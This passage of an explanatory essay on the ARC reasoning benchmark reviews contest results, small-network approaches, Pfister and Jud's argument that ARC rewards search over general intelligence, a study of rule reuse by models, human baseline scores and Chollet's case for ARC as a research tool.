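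Other harnesses give models more help. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that made models write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what had happened so far and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, against 13.33% with the official one. The procedure reran any game with a score below 80 and kept the better result, which raises the score slightly. More importantly, the designers supplied a method for discovering rules, which is a prior in Chollet's terms. Astra did something similar without such instructions. According to ARC Prize, it expressed the mechanics of the games as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking them.

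### The offline contest and small networks

The contests offer a check on the commercial scores, because entrants cannot send the private tasks to a company's server. The winning score in the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest was 24.03%, at a computing cost of $0.20 a task. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, as Faisal reports, and three other teams also passed 85%. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Chen's score came from the hidden part of the test and that the system ran offline. Tufa Labs, which Cole and Osman's team joined after winning ARCathon, came second and won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

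Program search also remained useful. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, at a cost of $0.000035 per task. Combined with the winning system of 2025, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with the 24.03% that had won the year before. *ARC Prize 2024* had already reported that program search and networks that produce the answer directly tend to solve different tasks.

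An offline system can still contain a language model trained on billions of words. Small networks trained from scratch are a better test of Lab42's claim that deep learning needs millions of examples. The most extreme is Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC, described in *ARC Prize 2025*. For each puzzle, it trains a new network on that puzzle alone, which takes about 20 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. The network has 76,000 weights, compared with billions in a large language model. CompressARC solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, with only a handful of grids to learn from each time.

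Networks that learn from many puzzles at once do better. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has seven million weights and improves its answer in up to 16 rounds, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) raised this to 50.0% with a modified version. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained another small network in an hour and a half on a single graphics card.

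Whether these results refute Lab42 depends on what counts as an example. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) explains that models of this type also train on the example pairs of the test tasks, along with many altered copies. The 800 public tasks have about three to five example pairs each, or roughly 2,400 to 4,000 human-written pairs in total. The Tiny Recursive Model adds a related set of puzzles and goes through its training material 100,000 times. It therefore needs only a few thousand original examples, and Lab42's "millions" is correct only if altered copies and repetitions count as examples.

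Small networks have more trouble with ARC-AGI-2, where a task often combines several rules. CompressARC solves 4% of it, Vakde's network 7% and the modified recursive model 8.3%. Faisal reports 35.69% on the public leaderboard for a 2026 network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch. That is higher than the 2025 winning entry's score on the private tasks, but far below the large commercial models, which score 90% or more. A small network can solve about half of the original puzzles without extensive pretraining, but such training still makes a large difference on the harder ones.

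## Whether a high ARC score shows general intelligence

In January 2025, a few weeks after ARC Prize announced o3's score of 87.5%, Pfister and Jud concluded that ARC cannot measure general intelligence or progress toward it. Both were at Lab42, the institute that had promoted the test. They accepted o3's score but argued that the unusual structure of ARC tasks lets a system succeed by searching, with little of the ability Lab42 had hoped to find.

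### Why search works on ARC

Their argument starts from core knowledge, the basic notions behind ARC. A programmer can write these notions as a small, finite set of operations on grids, as Hodel did. Every rule combines some of these operations, so a solver always faces the same kind of problem, which is to choose the right operations and combine them.

ARC also lets a solver check possible rules against the example pairs before answering, and each test input has exactly one correct output. A program can therefore test and discard rules for as long as its computing budget allows, and may find the right one with little ability to judge which rules are plausible.

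Pfister and Jud argue that most real problems lack both features. Someone planning a long journey must decide what matters, such as time and money, before comparing routes. Pfister and Jud call deciding what matters "exploration" and searching for the best route "exploitation", and they consider exploration much harder. In their view, ARC requires no exploration because every solver knows in advance to look for the simplest rule built from core knowledge.

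Trial and error without consequences is also rare outside puzzles. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a mistake at the wheel can cause a serious accident. A robot can practise grasping a cup in a simulator, but only if somebody already understands the situation well enough to simulate it. If this is right, Grewe was wrong to say in 2022 that a solution to ARC would carry over one to one to cars and drones.

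### A test in unknown worlds

Pfister and Jud keep Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence but offer their own definition. A skill is the ability to achieve a specific goal under known conditions, while intelligence is the ability to create new skills for previously unknown conditions. An agent is more intelligent if it achieves more diverse goals in more diverse worlds, more efficiently and with less knowledge. "Knowledge" includes any skills the agent already has, and a "world" may be the physical universe, a game or a mathematical system. Pfister and Jud give no formula, so their definition can't be used to rank a system that does very well in three worlds against one that does passably in ten.

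The No Free Lunch theorems seem to rule out any such general ability. They show that all algorithms perform equally well on average over every possible problem, so an algorithm that does better on some must do worse on others. Pfister and Jud reply that intelligence only has to work in worlds with some regularity, since there is nothing to learn in a completely random world. They want to assume little beyond that regularity. Chollet limits his comparison to tasks that matter to people, but Pfister and Jud regard even core knowledge as a human outlook that could mislead a machine in a world with different physics.

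Their proposed benchmark would place each system in, for example, ten worlds it knows nothing about. In one, it would control a robot on a simulated Mars and have to build housing for astronauts. In another, it would have an alien body on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe and have to produce a particular chemical element. In a third, it would play a strategy game against people, and in a fourth, it could only observe the world and predict what happens. No system would enter the same world twice. Early versions of the benchmark could use simpler worlds.

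Testing systems in many different worlds would avoid ARC's single format, but such a test would be much harder to build. Pfister and Jud acknowledge that every world would have to run on existing computers and come from human imagination, so a heavily trained system might still learn skills specific to such worlds. They suggest counting training time and requiring systems to be compact. It would also be hard to tell from performance in a four-dimensional universe whether a machine had reached human level, which was Lab42's original goal.

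### How far the argument holds

The criticism that ARC tasks combine a small set of operations does not by itself show that the tasks are easy. Every computer program combines a small set of instructions, yet programming can be hard. The difficulty depends on how long the combinations are. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps. The organisers conceded in *ARC Prize 2024* that a large fraction of the original tasks were too vulnerable to brute force to carry a useful signal toward AGI. ARC-AGI-2 has longer rules, and Case and Danger's search program solved only 13.33% of its public tasks. The criticism is therefore most convincing for ARC-AGI-1, the version that Lab42 used.

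Pfister and Jud's account of o3 is less well supported. They say o3 tried huge numbers of combinations of predefined operations, and they cite Chollet's description of its search in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). But in that announcement Chollet says he can only speculate about how o3 works. He also thinks o3 expressed its candidate rules in natural language, which a computer cannot run on the example grids. If he is right, o3 could check a rule against the examples only by further reasoning, and it lacked the fast, exact check that their argument depends on.

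According to the announcement, o3 made six attempts at each task in the cheaper run and 1,024 in the larger one. In both runs, an attempt averaged about 56,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts and 12 points higher with 1,024. Most of the score therefore did not depend on hundreds of repeated attempts, though o3 may have tried many rules within each attempt.

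Later models cost far less to run. Pfister and Jud put the larger o3 run at $3,460 a task. ARC Prize raised its estimate tenfold in March 2025 but lowered it to $4,560 that December, when it switched to the prices of a newer OpenAI model. By February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues had reported 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 at $1.88 a task, less than the $5 or so that ARC Prize had paid people. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while a version designed to reason longer used 138,000. Ninety-six tokens are too few for massive trial and error, although a model might also need few steps because it remembers similar puzzles.

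The complaint about enormous searches applies mainly to o3's expensive run. The complaint that ARC poses one narrow kind of problem does not depend on cost, and it was just as valid in 2022, when Lab42 presented ARC as an IQ test for algorithms.

The timing still raises the suspicion that Pfister and Jud changed their standard once a machine met it. In their paper, they recount how critics denied that chess, Go and translation showed intelligence once machines had mastered them. Their argument is about the tasks, though, so it would apply whatever the score. Pfister had also described success on ARC as only one step toward human-level AI in early 2024, before o3. But his organisation's position did change. In January 2023, Mindfire made a human-level ARC score the condition for a real breakthrough. Two years later, after a machine had scored above the 85% that Mindfire had given as the human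 score, Lab42's researchers attributed the result to knowledge and computing resources rather than intelligence.

### Games in which every action counts

ARC-AGI-3 meets some of these objections. As Zeng and colleagues describe it, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of colour numbers and a list of permitted actions. Nobody tells it what the objects are, what the actions do or what the goal is, so it has to work these out for itself. Extra actions lower its score, including those it uses to experiment.

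ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra worked out the rules of each unfamiliar game as it played and used this working model to plan. This is evidence against Pfister and Jud's claim that simulation helps only in already familiar domains.

The evidence comes from small games, however, where a wasted move lowers the score, while a driver's mistake may be irreversible. The games also share a grid format and rely on core knowledge, so they are much less varied than the worlds that Pfister and Jud propose. The score still doesn't account for anything the model learned beforehand.

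### Training, probing and Goodhart's law

That last problem affects every version of ARC, since the contests limited computing power only during the test. Pfister and Jud take heavy training on artificial puzzles as a sign that a system relies on skill.

Contestants could also run their programs on the private set several hundred times, seeing their scores but not the tasks. If a team adds one operation to its program and the score rises from 30 to 31, the operation probably helps with a hidden task, so the team can keep it. *ARC Prize 2024* estimates that organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 tasks and acknowledges a significant risk that entrants had fitted their systems to those tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers used one hidden set for scores during the contest and another for the final result.

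Pfister and Jud see these practices as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lab42 helped make ARC a target by offering prizes for high scores. Teams then refined their lists of operations, generated practice puzzles and probed the hidden set, because this raised scores whether or not it brought general intelligence closer. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) describes the same pressure on commercial laboratories, for which a high score is also good marketing.

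Some commercial models have learned about ARC itself. ARC Prize gives them each puzzle as rows of numbers, without mentioning ARC or its colours. Yet when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning included green for 3 and magenta for 6, the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. *ARC Prize 2025* infers that the model's training included enough ARC data for it to recognise the format from the numbers alone.

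This does not show that the model had seen the hidden tasks, but if those tasks closely resemble the public ones, familiarity could help a model solve them. ARC Prize believes that this is happening on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though it cannot tell whether developers intend it or how much it raises scores. It is also unclear how much training on public tasks raised o3's score. OpenAI used 75% of the public training tasks to train the version that ARC Prize tested, and ARC Prize had no version without that training for comparison. Using those tasks was legitimate, since Chollet published them to teach solvers the core knowledge they would need, but it makes the score harder to interpret.

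### Whether models can reuse a rule

Even a correct answer to a new puzzle leaves open how well the model understands the rule. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, investigated this with the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They expected someone who had grasped a rule to be able to use it in several ways, so they added five exercises to the usual one. For Lab42's green and yellow puzzle, these would be:

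- Definition: write a program that fills the enclosed areas of any grid.
- Classification: decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule.
- Generation: invent a new pair that follows it.
- Editing: repair a pair that contains a mistake.
- Inversion: start from an output with yellow areas and produce an input that would lead to it.

For each task, computer programs generated new grids and checked the answers. A model passed a task only if it solved all five exercises. The researchers also wrote 50 new tasks, called P-ARC. The table gives the results over two runs.

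| Model | ARC-AGI-1, usual test | ARC-AGI-1, all five exercises | P-ARC, usual test | P-ARC, all five exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

The usual test can misrank models. Kimi scored nine points below MiniMax on it but passed nearly twice as many tasks on all five exercises.

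The size of the drop is less informative, because much of it comes from requiring the model to pass all five exercises on the same task. GPT-5.4 scored between 74% and 85% on each exercise, close to its result on the usual test. If its successes had been independent, it would have passed all five on only 34% of tasks, and it did better than that.

Beger and colleagues also checked whether varied exercises exposed more failures than repeated ones. They took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five exercises. Giving it each exercise once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it a single exercise five times did so in 20.2%. The difference was about five percentage points, so most of the failures look like ordinary unreliability.

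The researchers put more weight on cases in which a model contradicted a rule it had stated correctly. GPT-5.4 wrote a program that solved a task's examples and its test in 639 cases, but it failed to invent a valid new pair in 113 of them (18%) and failed at inversion in 80 (13%). However, each exercise took place in a new conversation, so the model could not consult its earlier program and had to infer the rule again. The failures therefore show that GPT-5.4 does not reliably find and apply the same rule twice, but they leave open whether it would misuse a rule it could still see.

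P-ARC gives more reason for doubt, since no model passed more than 8% of the new tasks on all five exercises. Models were especially poor at spotting people's mistakes, and accepted between 47% and 71% of these wrong answers as correct. Familiarity with the public tasks may explain part of the gap between the two sets, but the researchers also judged the new tasks to be harder. They tested the models at low reasoning effort, which probably lowered the scores, since Claude's score on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 37.6% to 21.8% without any reasoning. The models also predate GPT-6, and the study has no human scores on the five exercises, so it can't show how far the models fell short of people.

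### What people score

Lab42 also lacked a consistent human score for the ordinary test, which it needed to tell when a program had caught up with people. It variously gave 80%, 85% and a range of 80 to 100%. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) measured human performance on all 800 public tasks with 1,729 people recruited online. Most participants received five randomly chosen tasks, with three attempts at each and no time limit per task.

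With three attempts per task, participants solved an average of 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks. With two attempts, the number ARC Prize allows, they solved 60.2% of the evaluation tasks. About a quarter of the people in the evaluation group dropped out before finishing, so the researchers calculated that the three-attempt average would have been 55.9% if those people had failed all their remaining tasks and 68.9% if they had solved them all.

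Lab42's figures look too high for an average person on the harder tasks, though they are reasonable for easy tasks or skilled solvers. An earlier estimate of 83.8% came from only 40 training tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2024*, two people who tried the original private set scored 97% and 98%. Vahdati and colleagues later overstated the average too, giving 77% for the evaluation tasks while citing the study by LeGris and colleagues, which found 64.2%.

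Statements that people can solve 100% of ARC refer to what a group can solve between them. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two testers had solved, but the average tester scored 60%. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, 790 of the 800 tasks were each solved by at least one participant.

When machines reached human level on ARC depends on whether they are compared with the average person or with a whole group of people. In December 2024, o3's cheaper run solved 82.8% of the public evaluation tasks, well above the 60.2% that people averaged with two attempts. The leading models came close to the group standard only in 2026.

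Individual human scores also cast some doubt on Chollet's view that failing ARC shows a near-total inability to adapt. About one participant in six solved none of the evaluation tasks they tried. Some may have lost interest, but presumably most people in this group can cope with unfamiliar situations in daily life.

### The case for ARC as a research tool

Chollet defends ARC without claiming that a high score proves general intelligence. In the announcement of o3's results, he called ARC a research tool for directing attention to unsolved problems and said that passing it was not the same as achieving AGI. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy tasks. According to The Decoder, he considers solving ARC necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Pfister and Jud quote him calling ARC a research tool and agree that it had served that purpose well.

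The best evidence that ARC is useful is that scores jumped when reasoning systems arrived. Between 2020 and 2024, language models improved greatly on many other tests but rose only from 0% to 5% on ARC. Then o3 scored 75.7%. Training on ARC tasks may account for part of the jump, but ARC still distinguished a new kind of system from models that were only larger. ARC Prize argues that no other benchmark could have shown the change so clearly.

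ARC Prize also responded to the problem of expensive searches by requiring, after o3, that costs be reported with scores. Its *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task because ARC Prize considers efficiency part of intelligence. The plot makes brute force visible, but not the amount of training behind a score.

By January 2026, ARC Prize had come close to agreeing with Pfister and Jud, who had objected that ARC supplies a familiar set of operations and examples for checking the answer. *ARC Prize 2025* states that reasoning systems can reliably automate a field when the underlying model knows enough about it and some signal shows whether an answer is right.

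Chollet proposes that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI, rather than when a system reaches a set score. By this criterion, a perfect score on any version of ARC means only that its designers must look for a new kind of task. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 each provided one until the leading models mastered them. ARC Prize would now have to find another, and failing to find one would not prove that none exists.
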